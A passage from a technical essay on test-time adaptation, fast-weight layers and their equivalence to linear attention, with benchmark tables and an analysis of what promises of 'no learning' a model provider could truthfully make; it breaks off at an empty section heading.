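Tent's objective cannot distinguish the two rows. It works when confident predictions are usually right, which is often the case. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, Tent had an error rate of 44.0 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent when the software only remeasured the signals and trained nothing. But when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, a much harder change, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3 to 79.8 per cent.

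For a single picture, the model can always lower the entropy by putting all the probability on the class that already has the most. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by training on batches of pictures, with the same parameters shared across each batch. But a model that gave every picture the same label with complete certainty would still have zero entropy on any batch.

### Collapse, and the case for starting again

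In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) ran adapting classifiers for much longer than earlier tests had. Each run contained 7.5 million pictures, and one kind of corruption gradually gave way to another, as fog might turn to rain. They counted a model as collapsed if its accuracy fell below that of the same model without adaptation. Their own method, RDumb, restores the released weights after every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 pictures.

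The table shows average accuracy at three levels of difficulty. ETA refines Tent by ignoring very uncertain predictions and pictures too similar to earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the released weights, and RDumb is ETA with resets.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
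| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

EATA was the only earlier method that did not collapse in these runs with the older type of network, but it collapsed when the team used a vision transformer. ETA collapsed even with the older network, though it had looked safe on the previous benchmark, which was a tenth as long. It scored 43.8 per cent there, against 18.0 per cent without adaptation.

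Resets do little harm because ETA adapts quickly. It reached its best accuracy after about 200 steps, so a model that starts again spends only a fifth of each 1,000-step interval catching up. In a separate test, accuracy was 42.1 per cent with resets every 125 steps, 46.7 per cent with resets every 1,000 and 46.4 per cent with resets every 2,000. The interval therefore matters little, provided it is long enough for the model to adapt. Press and colleagues also found that a collapsing model's weights grew very large only after it had lost its accuracy, so an operator could not use weight size as an early warning.

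Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested in *The Entropy Enigma* whether a model collapses because it becomes surer of its wrong guesses, as the cat-and-dog example might suggest. They trained the model only on pictures it had misclassified at the start. Its accuracy on other pictures still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when they trained it on all the pictures.

The network computes a vector for each picture just before it chooses a label. In the team's explanation, lowering entropy pulls these vectors into tighter groups. At first the groups stay close to those formed by the training pictures, which makes new pictures easier to classify. After many more steps they drift away, and accuracy falls. Wrong guesses on individual pictures therefore do less harm at first than the example implies, and the serious damage comes from many small changes that add up.

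### Slower teachers and partial resets

A popular way to make adaptation more stable uses two copies of the model. One copy, the student, trains to match the answers of the other, the teacher, whose weights are a slow running average of the student's. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, show that the average only delays collapse. With the usual setting, the teacher keeps 99.9 per cent of its old weights at each step and takes 0.1 per cent from the student. The released weights therefore make up 37 per cent of the average after 1,000 steps and less than 1 per cent after 5,000, when the teacher consists almost entirely of earlier students and includes their mistakes.

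The remedy is to freeze the teacher. In one test, a model with an averaged teacher scored 27.3 per cent on a standard series of corrupted pictures, but 7.9 per cent when the series repeated 20 times. With a frozen teacher, the scores were 28.8 and 31.3 per cent. In long runs of four published methods, the original versions fell at least one point below the unadapted model in 21 of 40 tests, while the versions with a frozen teacher did so in three.

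Freezing the teacher also limits the student's performance. CoTTA, for example, scored 52.8 per cent on long runs of corrupted ImageNet pictures with its averaged teacher but 35.4 with a frozen one. At the usual batch size, RDumb still had the best average, 53.3 per cent against 50.5 for the next best method, but a method with a frozen teacher came first with small batches. Three years of more elaborate designs had not clearly improved on regularly resetting the model.

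*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) improved on resetting at fixed intervals by choosing when to reset and which layers to include. Collapsing models tend to assign every picture to a few classes, so the system measures how concentrated the predictions are in each batch and resets when the concentration rises above its running average. It resets the layers nearest the output, where damage usually begins, and includes more layers when the concentration is further above the average. On the hardest level of the RDumb benchmark, this raised accuracy to 22.2 per cent, from 15.4 for the same adaptation method with resets at fixed intervals. Both changes contributed to the gain. In a version of the test where the full system scored 21.4 per cent, resetting every layer reduced the score to 16.0 and using fixed intervals reduced it to 17.2.

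These selective resets do not return the model to its released state. The early layers often keep their changes, and the system also pulls the model back towards a running average of earlier adapted weights to preserve useful knowledge. Lim and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it does help accuracy, but pictures from before a reset can still affect predictions after it. An operator could truthfully say that such a model "resets regularly", and customers could easily take that to mean that nothing carries over.

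### Language models that train for one task

Training a language model on a single task avoids most of the danger of long runs, because the operator can discard the changes before the next task. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues took this approach in 2024 with ARC, a collection of puzzles that each show a few coloured grids before and after a transformation. The solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. The method turns the examples into a small training set by hiding one answer at a time and adding rotated and reflected copies. It then trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on that one puzzle and discards it afterwards. Unlike Tent, the method can train on some correct answers, which the puzzle supplies.

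A question about a long document comes with no solved examples, so the model has to train on the document itself. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs*, found that whether this helps depends on which passages the model trains on. On LongBench-v2, a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters answered 40.4 per cent of the questions correctly without training and 38.9 per cent after training on random passages. It scored 45.9 per cent when another model that had the correct answers chose the passages. *Select-TTT* found a similar gap with chat histories.

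In the practical version of the method, the model copies out up to eight passages that seem relevant to the question. The software takes 16 gradient steps on them, and the adapted model then answers with the whole document still in its context. This raised the score from 30.7 to 35.3 per cent for documents of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, but only from 46.7 to 47.7 per cent for shorter ones. The software discards the adapted copy after each question and starts the next one from the released weights, so the choice of passages for one question doesn't affect later ones.

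Test-time reinforcement learning, which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model on unlabelled questions, using its own answers in place of an answer key. The model answers each question many times, the software treats the most common answer as correct, and training rewards the attempts that gave it. Training runs over the whole set of questions, so what the model gains from one question can affect how it answers the next.

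Suppose the model answers a question ten times, giving 12 four times, 15 three times and three other numbers once each. 12 wins the vote, so training makes it more likely. If 12 is right, the model has gained a correct training label for a question it usually gets wrong. If 15 is right, training makes the correct answer less likely. A vote is often more reliable than a single guess, but it shares the weakness of Tent's objective because it measures agreement rather than correctness.

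### Edits that are meant to last

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues introduced SEAL in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. In SEAL, a model writes its own training examples and settings, and ordinary gradient descent then updates its weights. Their summary calls the updates persistent, but Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Editing* that SEAL discards the adapted weights after each episode. The changes could outlast the text that led to them, but here too somebody has to decide to keep them.

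Zhang and Li's own system does keep them. The open model Qwen3.8-27B writes programs that change its weights directly, without gradients. In each generation, eight separate sessions each produce one candidate edit. The software tests the candidates on 500 problems that the model cannot read and merges the best one into the weights if it improves accuracy. The edited model then writes the next edits. Over five generations, the last of which added nothing, accuracy on those problems rose from 73.95 to 76.45 per cent. On 500 other problems not used for selection, it rose from 76.30 to 77.75 per cent. A smaller gain is to be expected on the second set, because choosing the best of eight candidates by their scores on the first set favours those that did well there by luck.

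Much smaller models may be able to do this too. *Self-WSP* (2026) reports that a model with 0.8 billion parameters edited itself repeatedly, and its best runs reached more than four times its original accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Typical runs made little progress after the first improvements. On an easier test, random changes did as well as the model's own edits, so some of the benefit comes from trying many changes and keeping the best. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent for household tasks that worked on its own weights over four nights and maintained an improvement throughout. It used reserved tasks to reject an edit that had done well on its own small tests, much like the checks Luo and colleagues used to prevent harmful updates.

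In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues report the largest clearly measured gain. They gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a programming session that blocked gradients and training. The model could run itself 20 times to test an edit or examine its internal signals. The software then tested the edit once on practice problems withheld from the session, and the model decided whether to submit or withdraw it.

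The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems, with eight attempts at each, from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. The main fault the model had found was that many of its answers never ended. Some repeated the same sentence until they reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. The edit reduced the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6 to 26.1 per cent. This could account for most of the gain in accuracy, so the model probably improved more at finishing its answers than at mathematics.

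Fan and colleagues emphasize that accuracy rose and never fell over eight sessions, but each session began from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The model withdrew or made no edit in five sessions. The three edits it submitted raised accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order, but three independent results would come out in rising order by chance one time in six. The two-billion-parameter model in the same family made no edit, and the four- and nine-billion-parameter models made edits that broke them. The team concludes that the ability appears only in large models, which is hard to reconcile with the result from *Self-WSP*, although the two set-ups differ.

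The team also argues that training and inference need not be separate stages, because editing requires only the equipment used to run the model. Their own procedure still separates the two stages. The copy of the model that wrote the edits kept its original weights for the whole session, and the software applied each edit only to test runs until the model submitted it.

The winning edit added 0.5 to a number called the time-step bias in all 48 of the model's Gated DeltaNet layers. According to the model, this makes the layers forget faster, so long reasoning is less likely to get stuck. The model had thus changed the slow weights that control how long its fast weights last. If an operator released the edited model, every user's sessions would start with the faster forgetting until somebody restored the old file.

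## Is the model learning, or only attending to its context?

Fast weights change without anyone editing the model file, and the researchers who design them disagree about whether to call this learning.

### Training or memorization

Sun and colleagues call updating the fast weights $W$ "training". They treat the text a model is reading as "an unlabeled dataset" and the fast weights as a small model that trains on it. The inner loop has the usual parts of training: examples, a loss, gradients and a learning rate. But they also write that in the outer loop $W$ is "merely a hidden state, not a parameter". Both descriptions are accurate, because the inner loop optimizes $W$, while the outer loop, which sets everything in the model file, treats $W$ as an intermediate result, like the hidden state of any recurrent network.

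In the ATLAS paper, Behrouz and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the term "test time memorization": the updates do not change the model's core parameters or its starting state, and typically no skill carries over to a new text once the memory has been cleared. Kim and Kothari similarly distinguish memory that belongs to one text from changes to the slow weights.

The second reason holds only if someone clears the memory, and an operator can skip that step. It is also odd to make learning depend on what happens afterwards. A student who crams for an exam and forgets everything within a month still learned the material.

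"Training", on the other hand, covers too much. Sun and colleagues count anything as a learner if it has one procedure for training and another for prediction. A learner can keep all its examples and predict by averaging their answers, giving the most weight to the examples closest to the new case. Statisticians call this the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Sun and colleagues show that, with a suitable measure of closeness, it is exactly softmax attention. The keys are the inputs, the values are the answers, and training adds a key-value pair to the KV cache. When attention returned about 11.2 from the stored values 10 and 20, that was this estimator's prediction from two data points. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) takes the same view under the name "test-time regression", in which each of these layers fits a function from keys to values as it reads. By this definition every transformer trains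 while it runs, even if its developers would say that it stopped learning at release.

### Gradient steps that add up to linear attention

For the simplest layers, the choice between the two descriptions makes no difference to the arithmetic. The gradient of the delta rule's squared-error loss is $(Wk - v)k^\top$, which is just $-v k^\top$ when $W$ is zero. Suppose a layer calculates the gradient for every token at $W = 0$ and then takes all the steps with a learning rate of 1:

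$$W = -\sum_i \nabla L_i(0) = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

This is the matrix that linear attention builds. Sun and colleagues checked the result with models of 125 million parameters, and both versions had a perplexity of 15.23. We can describe the layer as training a small model on the text or as attending to the text, and no test of its outputs could show either description to be wrong.

A delta-rule layer differs only in taking each gradient at the current $W$ instead of at zero, so in the two-key example, where the layer stores 5 and then 1, it ends with $(3.8, -1.6)$ instead of $(5.6, 0.8)$. Arguably, only the delta-rule layer learns, because what it writes depends on what it has already stored.

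The effect of that dependence varies with the design. It helped Sun and colleagues' layers, which did much better with small groups of tokens than with one large one. *DeltaTTT* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that it hurt a language model of about 550 million parameters whose memory was a small nonlinear network like LaCT's. The paper compared the usual updates with updates that took every gradient at the starting weights and so ignored earlier writes. The table gives the percentage of hidden items found, averaged over texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. DeltaTTT is the paper's own design.

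| Updates | Pass key | Number | Long random identifier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the current weights | 44.9 | 28.1 | 11.8 | 28.3 |
| At the starting weights | 90.9 | 15.8 | 7.0 | 37.9 |
| DeltaTTT | 91.7 | 51.0 | 8.7 | 50.5 |

Ignoring earlier writes gave a better average only because of the pass key, the easiest of the three items. It did worse on the other two.

Li and colleagues think that nonlinear memories are hard to train in a single pass. When they fitted a plain matrix and a two-layer network to the same fixed set of keys and values, the matrix could have the lower error after one pass, and the network did better only after many. DeltaTTT therefore trains its two layers separately, each with its own target and its own delta-rule update at the current weights. So taking account of earlier writes can help a nonlinear memory too, if each layer's task is easy enough to learn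 in one pass.

### A theorem about deeper memories

*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) extended the equivalence to inner models with several layers. The theorem requires the last layer to be linear, with no constant added. Such a model can be written as $f(x) = W \phi(x)$, where $\phi$ represents all the earlier layers, which turn the input into a list of features.

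The proof relies on a simple fact about gradients. For a matrix, the gradient from one example is always the outer product of two vectors: the error signal at the matrix's output and the features at its input. Each step therefore adds an outer product to $W$, as linear attention does. If the layer takes one step per token, its output after token $t$ is

$$o_t = \Big(W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} g_i\, \phi_{i-1}(k_i)^\top\Big)\, \phi_t(q_t)$$

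Here $\phi_i$ is the feature function after $i$ updates, and $g_i$ is the learning rate times the change in output that would reduce the loss fastest. In linear attention terms, the features of the key act as the key, $g_i$ as the value, and the features of the query as the query. Momentum fits this form too, because it only rescales each $g_i$.

A delta-rule layer has no earlier layers, so its features are just its keys, and $g_i$ is the error in the reading. In the two-key example the errors are 5 and $-2$:

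$$W = 5 \times (1, 0) + (-2) \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8,\ -1.6)$$

So the delta-rule layer does what a linear attention layer would do if it stored the values 5 and $-2$ instead of 5 and 1. But computing the $-2$ requires first reading the memory. In ordinary linear attention, each key and value depends on that layer's input for one token. In the theorem's version, both $g_i$ and the features can depend on all the input the layer has processed so far. "Linear attention" here describes the form of the sum, and the terms in the sum may still come from a process that behaves much like learning.

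The same algebra applies to training before release. Suppose a developer trains a network with a linear last layer by plain gradient descent, one example at a time. The trained last layer equals its starting weights plus one outer product for each training example, so the released network performs linear attention over its training set. That network still learned, so rewriting an inner loop as linear attention doesn't by itself show that the inner loop isn't learning.

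Liu and colleagues' formula also fits LaCT less closely than the title suggests. LaCT rescales its weights after every update, so they are no longer a simple sum over the text, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It also passes each accumulated gradient through Muon, the method that evens out an update. The formula instead applies Muon to each token's contribution separately, which generally gives a different result.

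### Running the inner loop backwards

Liu and colleagues' experiments more directly challenge the idea that these layers store values under keys and look them up later. They trained models from scratch with gradient ascent in the inner loop, so that every update made the memory worse at returning the right value. In another test, they read from the memory with each token's key instead of its query. They used a LaCT language model with 760 million parameters, a LaCT model that draws scenes from new angles, and ViTTT, an image classifier with test-time training layers.

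| Version | Perplexity on text | Picture quality (decibels) | Images classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |

Neither change did significant harm, and both slightly improved the language model. In a third test, the team gave trained models extra inner steps during use. The memory fitted its keys and values better, but the language model and the drawing model both got worse. The team also found that the queries and keys in a trained drawing model lie in different regions, so the layer retrieves values using queries unlike the keys it stored them under.

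The gradient-ascent result is less surprising than it looks. All three models use a loss equal to minus the dot product of the value and the memory's output, so reversing the sign of the gradient has exactly the same effect as reversing the sign of the value. During training, the slow weights can learn to produce values of the opposite sign, or later layers can flip the output back. A memory that holds the negative of every value holds the same information. Liu and colleagues also explain the result by a sign change that the slow weights absorb, but that explanation makes the result weak evidence against storage.

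With squared error, reversing the sign of the new value would not compensate for gradient ascent. For example, a delta-rule layer with $W = (5, 0)$ returns 3 for the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the new value for that key is 1, gradient descent changes the output to 1. Gradient ascent with the value's sign reversed changes it to 7, because the update adds the old output a second time instead of removing it. Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to Titans and ATLAS, which use squared error, but they had no public code to test this.

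The result with keys in place of queries is also consistent with retrieval from memory, because a token that reads with its own key still gets back what earlier tokens with similar keys stored. In LaCT's language models, the token can't get back its own value, because each chunk reads the memory before writing to it.

Extra inner steps can lower the inner loss while making the model worse at its real task. This is harder to reconcile with a simple storage account. If the layer's job were to store values as accurately as possible, a better fit should help, or at least do no harm. Liu and colleagues attribute the harm to a mismatch, because the outer loop had prepared the rest of the network for a memory that takes the usual number of steps. A tester therefore could not use the inner loss to measure how much a model had learned from a text.

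These experiments are evidence against the view that the layer tries to memorize pairs exactly and that its performance depends on how well it does so. They do not show that the fast weights store nothing from the text. Titans' memory retrieved most of the numbers hidden in long texts even without attention, so its state must have contained them. Liu and colleagues measured perplexity, image quality and classification, none of which requires exact recall. The tests of E²-TTT showed that a model can lose most of its recall with hardly any change in perplexity.

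### How much of the inner loop a model needs

If a test-time training layer is close to linear attention, we should be able to simplify it without losing much. Liu and colleagues removed the parts of LaCT's inner loop one by one until only linear attention remained.

| Change, on top of those above | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original LaCT | 16.43 |
| Update only the last layer | 15.93 |
| Stop rescaling the weights | 16.31 |
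| Replace the inner network with one matrix | 16.23 |
| Use a fixed learning rate | 16.12 |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 |
| Remove Muon, leaving linear attention | 16.80 |

Plain linear attention was 0.37 worse than the original and 0.87 worse than the best version. The simplified layers were also much faster, because their updates no longer depend on one another, so software can process the whole text in parallel. Linear attention handled about 125 million tokens a second, compared with 4.3 million for the original layer.

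The first change, updating only the last layer, matters most for the dispute because it keeps the feature function $\phi$ fixed and so removes one of the differences between the layer and linear attention. The language model improved with this change, so letting the features change with the text seems to have done more harm than good in LaCT.

Other designs do benefit from it. Loo, Tumma and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTTT*, built a two-layer memory in which both layers update at every token. They approximated these updates in parallel by guessing the gradients for the whole text and refining the guess. Their models, with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, had lower perplexity than Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 and were better at finding facts in documents. Gated DeltaNet is the one-layer case of the same memory, so the comparison suggests that a memory can gain from changing its own features.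 DeltaTTT also supports this, averaging 50.5 per cent on the hidden-item tests against 40.5 for a plain matrix with learned starting weights.

The theorem does not cover TTT-E2E. NVIDIA's project page for Liu and colleagues' paper limits the analysis to layers that train on keys and values. In TTT-E2E, attention and other nonlinear layers come after the updated MLPs. Each matrix still changes by a sum of outer products, as in any gradient training, but the whole model does not reduce to a layer of linear attention. The word "training" fits TTT-E2E most clearly because its updates use the same loss as pretraining.

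### Frozen transformers described as learners

The translation also runs in the other direction. Some researchers describe in-context learning in frozen transformers as a form of weight update.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave a transformer pairs of inputs and answers, $(x_i, y_i)$, followed by a new input $x$. They showed how to choose the slow weights of one linear attention layer so that its output matches the prediction of a linear model after one step of gradient descent on the $N$ pairs. Starting from zero, the prediction is

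$$\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i^\top x)$$

This is linear attention with the inputs as keys, the answers as values and the new input as the query. A fast-weight layer does the same arithmetic, but here the starting point is a layer that people normally describe as attending.

They then trained such layers on random linear problems with ten inputs and ten examples each, without training them to imitate gradient descent. The trained layers made almost exactly the same predictions as one gradient step, even on inputs larger than any in training, and their weights matched the construction apart from a rescaling that has no effect. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that for one linear attention layer and this kind of data, no other solution has a lower loss. Von Oswald and colleagues also found that models with several layers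 did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, because they had also learned to transform the data between steps. They expected this mechanism to explain only a limited part of what full transformers do.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, made a more general claim. In a transformer, the output of attention goes into an MLP, whose first matrix is $W$. For a given token, let $a_C$ be the output of attention when the context is present and $a$ the output when it is missing. The MLP would receive the same signal without the context if its matrix changed by

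$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Suppose $W = (2, 4)$, $a = (1, 0)$ and $a_C = (1, 0.5)$. The matrix gives $2 + 2 = 4$ with the context and 2 without it. The formula gives $\Delta W = (2, 0)$, so the changed matrix is $(4, 4)$. It returns 4 for $a$, the same output the original matrix gives with the context. Real transformer blocks also add the attention output to the token's own vector, so the exact version must also change a constant term.

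The result holds for softmax attention, recurrent layers and anything else that can take in a context. Dherin and colleagues confirmed it in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear problems, where the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a version for blocks like those in Google's Gemma models. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extend the result to every position in the text and to later blocks, though they too tested it only on simple linear problems.

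Dherin and colleagues call the change implicit because the calculation with altered weights is "never performed on the hardware". The change differs from token to token. In the example, another token might have $a = (0, 1)$ and $a_C = (0.5, 1)$. The output should be 5, but the matrix $(4, 4)$ gives 4, so this token requires a different $\Delta W$. The team found that one fixed change could approximate a context's effect on many tokens if they fitted it to enough of them, but they tried this only in a single-layer model on linear problems.

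Dherin and colleagues also show that the implicit changes made as each token arrives can be written as gradient descent. They point out that this is true of any sequence of additions to a matrix, since one can always invent a loss whose gradient gives the required change. The identity holds even for a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing and cannot usefully learn from its context. Their experiments on linear problems are better evidence that something like learning occurs. In these, the implicit changes reduced the error at about the same rate as actual training on the same examples and pointed in similar directions.

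### Doubts about real language models

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that a transformer's ability to imitate gradient descent does not mean that language models do so. The transformers in the earlier experiments had trained only on the kind of problem used to test them, whereas language models train on ordinary text and learn in context without being trained specifically to do so. The constructed weights are also very different from real ones. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, the construction would require more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, but in the real model far fewer are close to zero.

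Researchers have also directly compared learning from examples in a prompt with training on them by gradient descent. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. Training on one example at a time does depend on order, though LLaMA-7B's answers varied much more when the examples were reordered in its prompt than when they were reordered in training. The model also favoured different next words depending on whether it was given a few examples in its prompt or trained on them. The ten most likely words overlapped less between these two versions than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Training also needed far more examples. When sorting news stories by topic, the trained model was 42 per cent accurate with eight examples and 69 per cent accurate with 512.

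These results are strong evidence against the claim that LLaMA-7B runs ordinary gradient descent on its examples. They don't contradict Dherin and colleagues' identity, but that identity holds for any transformer, so we can learn little from it about how a particular one uses its examples. The results also don't show that in-context learning isn't learning. A model might recognize a task from its examples and use what it already knows, as Shen and colleagues suggest, or it might use some other method that improves with more data.

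### What this does to a rule about stored numbers

Linear attention shows that the usual rule, that a model learns only if its weights change, can depend on how the software runs the model. One server could run a linear attention layer by keeping a list of keys and values, and another by adding them into a matrix. Both use the same model file and give the same answers, apart from rounding. Under that rule, the model learns on the second server but not on the first, so a provider could stop its model from learning by changing the software, and users would notice a difference only in speed and memory use.

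The same method works for a delta-rule layer. The software can store the keys and the errors, 5 and $-2$ in the example, and add up their contributions whenever it needs a reading. The text then affects later answers in exactly the same way, even though the software never builds a matrix of fast weights.

The translation between attention and weight updates is not equally good in both directions. A fast-weight matrix is stored in the server's memory, and the same matrix is used for every later query. An operator can copy it, save it or load it into another customer's session. The implicit weight change in a frozen transformer exists only in the mathematical description, and each token has a separate one. Nobody has offered a translation of TTT-E2E into attention that would let an operator run it with fixed weights.

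But an operator can also copy, save and reload a KV cache. If the software never cleared the cache, a transformer with frozen weights could carry a customer's confidential text into the next session, as a fast-weight model could. It would
 preserve the text more exactly, because the cache keeps a separate entry for each token. Behrouz and colleagues ask whether anything carries over once the memory is cleared, and the answer is the same for a KV cache, which stores the text as a list, as for fast weights, which store it as a matrix.

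## What could "no learning" mean, and which versions can these systems meet?

Software can get the same answers from a list of keys and values as from a matrix, so one way to define learning is by behaviour alone, ignoring storage. David Abel of Google DeepMind and co-authors have published three accounts of this kind. They come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent acts, observes the result and tries to collect reward. All three treat an agent as a function that takes a history, everything the agent has observed and done so far, and returns a probability for each possible next action. A chatbot fits this description, with the user's messages as observations and its own replies as actions.

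### Learning as a search that may never end

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) choose a set of simpler agents, called a basis, and describe another agent as switching between members of the basis as its history grows. That agent is a continual learner if it never settles on one member for good.

A delta-rule memory with a single address and a write strength of 1 returns whatever value it stored last. Suppose the values are always 5 or 1. If the basis contains a machine that always returns 5 and a machine that always returns 1, the memory switches between them whenever the value changes, so it never stops learning as long as new values keep arriving. If the basis instead contains a machine that returns the latest value, the memory behaves exactly like that machine from the start, so it never switches and has nothing left to learn.

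Abel and colleagues prove that this freedom is general. For any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases leave out the agent itself but can reproduce it by switching among their members. *Position* (2026), which argues that reinforcement learning systems should keep learning after release, points out that choosing a different basis or learning rule can therefore turn a continual learner into a non-continual one, or the reverse.

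Abel and colleagues raise the objection that this makes the definition vacuous. They reply that any definition of continual learning probably has to rest on an arbitrary reference point, and that practical limits narrow the choice. Someone building a neural network has an obvious basis, in which each member is the network with one setting of its weights, and gradient descent switches between members. The distinction can also matter in practice. In one of their tests, agents moved around a simulated grid that had a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of changing at random among ten versions. An agent with a constant learning rate earned more reward than one whose learning rate shrank to zero.

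That reply is convincing for people who design agents, since they gain nothing by choosing an odd basis. But a provider that has promised "no learning" has a reason to choose one. If the basis contains the whole system, including its update rule, the system never switches, so the promise holds even for a classifier that trains itself for years.

With the obvious choice of basis, TTT-E2E switches about once every 1,000 tokens. It remains a continual learner even if the operator restores the released weights after every conversation, because the weights change again in the next one. So the definition doesn't distinguish a model that resets from one that accumulates changes.

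This definition is also too lenient for a guarantee. An agent counts as having stopped learning if it settles after just one possible history, even if it keeps learning in all the others. A customer would want it to have stopped in every history, starting on the day of release. Abel and colleagues also prove that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent ever settles.

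### Counting the states an agent still needs

*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) deals with agents that fit inside a finite computer. Such an agent has a limited number of internal states. A state includes everything about the agent, such as its weights, memory and update rules. Abel and colleagues consider the smallest number of states needed to reproduce the agent's behaviour from a given moment onward. That number can fall over time but never rise, and the agent's behaviour has converged when the number can fall no further.

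Suppose an agent plays slot machine A once, then slot machine B once. After that, it plays B forever if only B paid out, and A forever otherwise. At the start it needs five states: one for the opening play, two to remember whether A paid out, and two for its final choice. After the first play it needs at most three, and after the second it needs only one.

The memory that returns the latest value needs two states from the start, one for 5 and one for 1, and that number never changes. By one definition, its behaviour has therefore converged before it stores anything. But the same memory never stops learning by a second definition, if the constant machines are the basis. Two definitions from the same group can thus classify a device that holds a single number in opposite ways.

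The count also fails to distinguish models that reset. After a complete reset, a system can again do everything it could do at release, so the number of states it needs never falls. By this measure, TTT-E2E with a reset and a frozen transformer whose cache the software clears have both converged at release. A classifier that had permanently collapsed to giving every picture the same label would also have converged, with one state, so convergence doesn't show that a system still works.

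Nobody could do the counting for a large model. Even if each of the 109 million fast weights in Kimi K3 could take only two values, they would have 2 to the power of 109 million possible settings. Abel and colleagues leave efficient ways of estimating the count to future work.

Their paper also defines convergence in performance, which happens when the largest possible difference in the agent's expected reward between two visits to the same internal state stops shrinking. They prove that behaviour and performance can converge at different times. For example, a frozen model gives worse answers about who holds an office after an election. A provider therefore cannot use steady test scores to define "no learning", nor can a customer treat a changed score as proof of learning.

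### Measuring how far input affects output

A different approach is to ask how much an agent's observations influence its actions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call this plasticity. For a conversation of $n$ turns, in which the agent receives an observation $O_i$ and then takes an action $A_i$, it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(O_{1:i};\, A_i \mid A_{1:i-1})$$

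Each term measures how much the observations so far reduce uncertainty about an action, in bits, for someone who already knows the earlier actions. If a user stores 5 or 1 at random each turn and reads the value back, the memory gains one bit of plasticity per turn, or 10 bits after ten turns. A machine that always returns 5 has zero plasticity, as does any agent whose actions depend only on the time or on its own earlier actions.

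A frozen transformer that repeats the latest number also scores 10 bits. The measure applies to any system that responds to its input, whether or not its weights change. Abel and colleagues show that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, which is the environment's power to affect what the agent does. A chatbot's environment includes the user, so promising zero plasticity would mean promising that no user can affect its replies.

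The measure also assigns zero plasticity to every agent in a deterministic environment, because the agent's observations could not have been different. A TTT-E2E model reading a fixed book would therefore score zero, even though it updates its weights throughout. Abel and colleagues discuss this result and suggest variants that measure how observations influence the agent's policy or internal state instead of its actions.

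Their formula also works for separate stretches of time, so a tester could measure how far the observations in one session influence the actions in a later one. This comes close to defining carry-over, but it leaves out any influence that the agent's earlier actions already reveal. If a model repeats a user's password in one session and again in the next, the second repetition scores zero because anyone who saw the first could have predicted it, even though the password carried over.

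### Six promises a provider could make

All three accounts depend on a choice of basis, of which states count, or of time period, so a provider would have to say what will stay the same. The table tests five kinds of system against six versions of the guarantee. No source lists these versions or gives these verdicts, which come from analyzing the designs as their papers describe them.

"Adaptation" in the last column means a classifier like Tent that keeps its updates for as long as it is in service. "If cleared" means the answer depends on what the operator's software does between sessions.

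| Promise | Frozen transformer | Delta-rule layer | Titans with reset | TTT-E2E with reset | Adaptation without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights: the model file does not change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, disputed |
| Running weights: no weights change in the server's memory | Yes, disputed | No, disputed | No | No | No |
| Update rule: no error-reducing rule changes anything | Yes, disputed | No | No | No | No, disputed |
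| Carry-over: no session affects a later one | If cleared | If cleared | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed function: the same full history always gives the same output probabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, disputed |
| Influence: input has no effect on output | No | No | No | No | No |

### Stored weights and running weights

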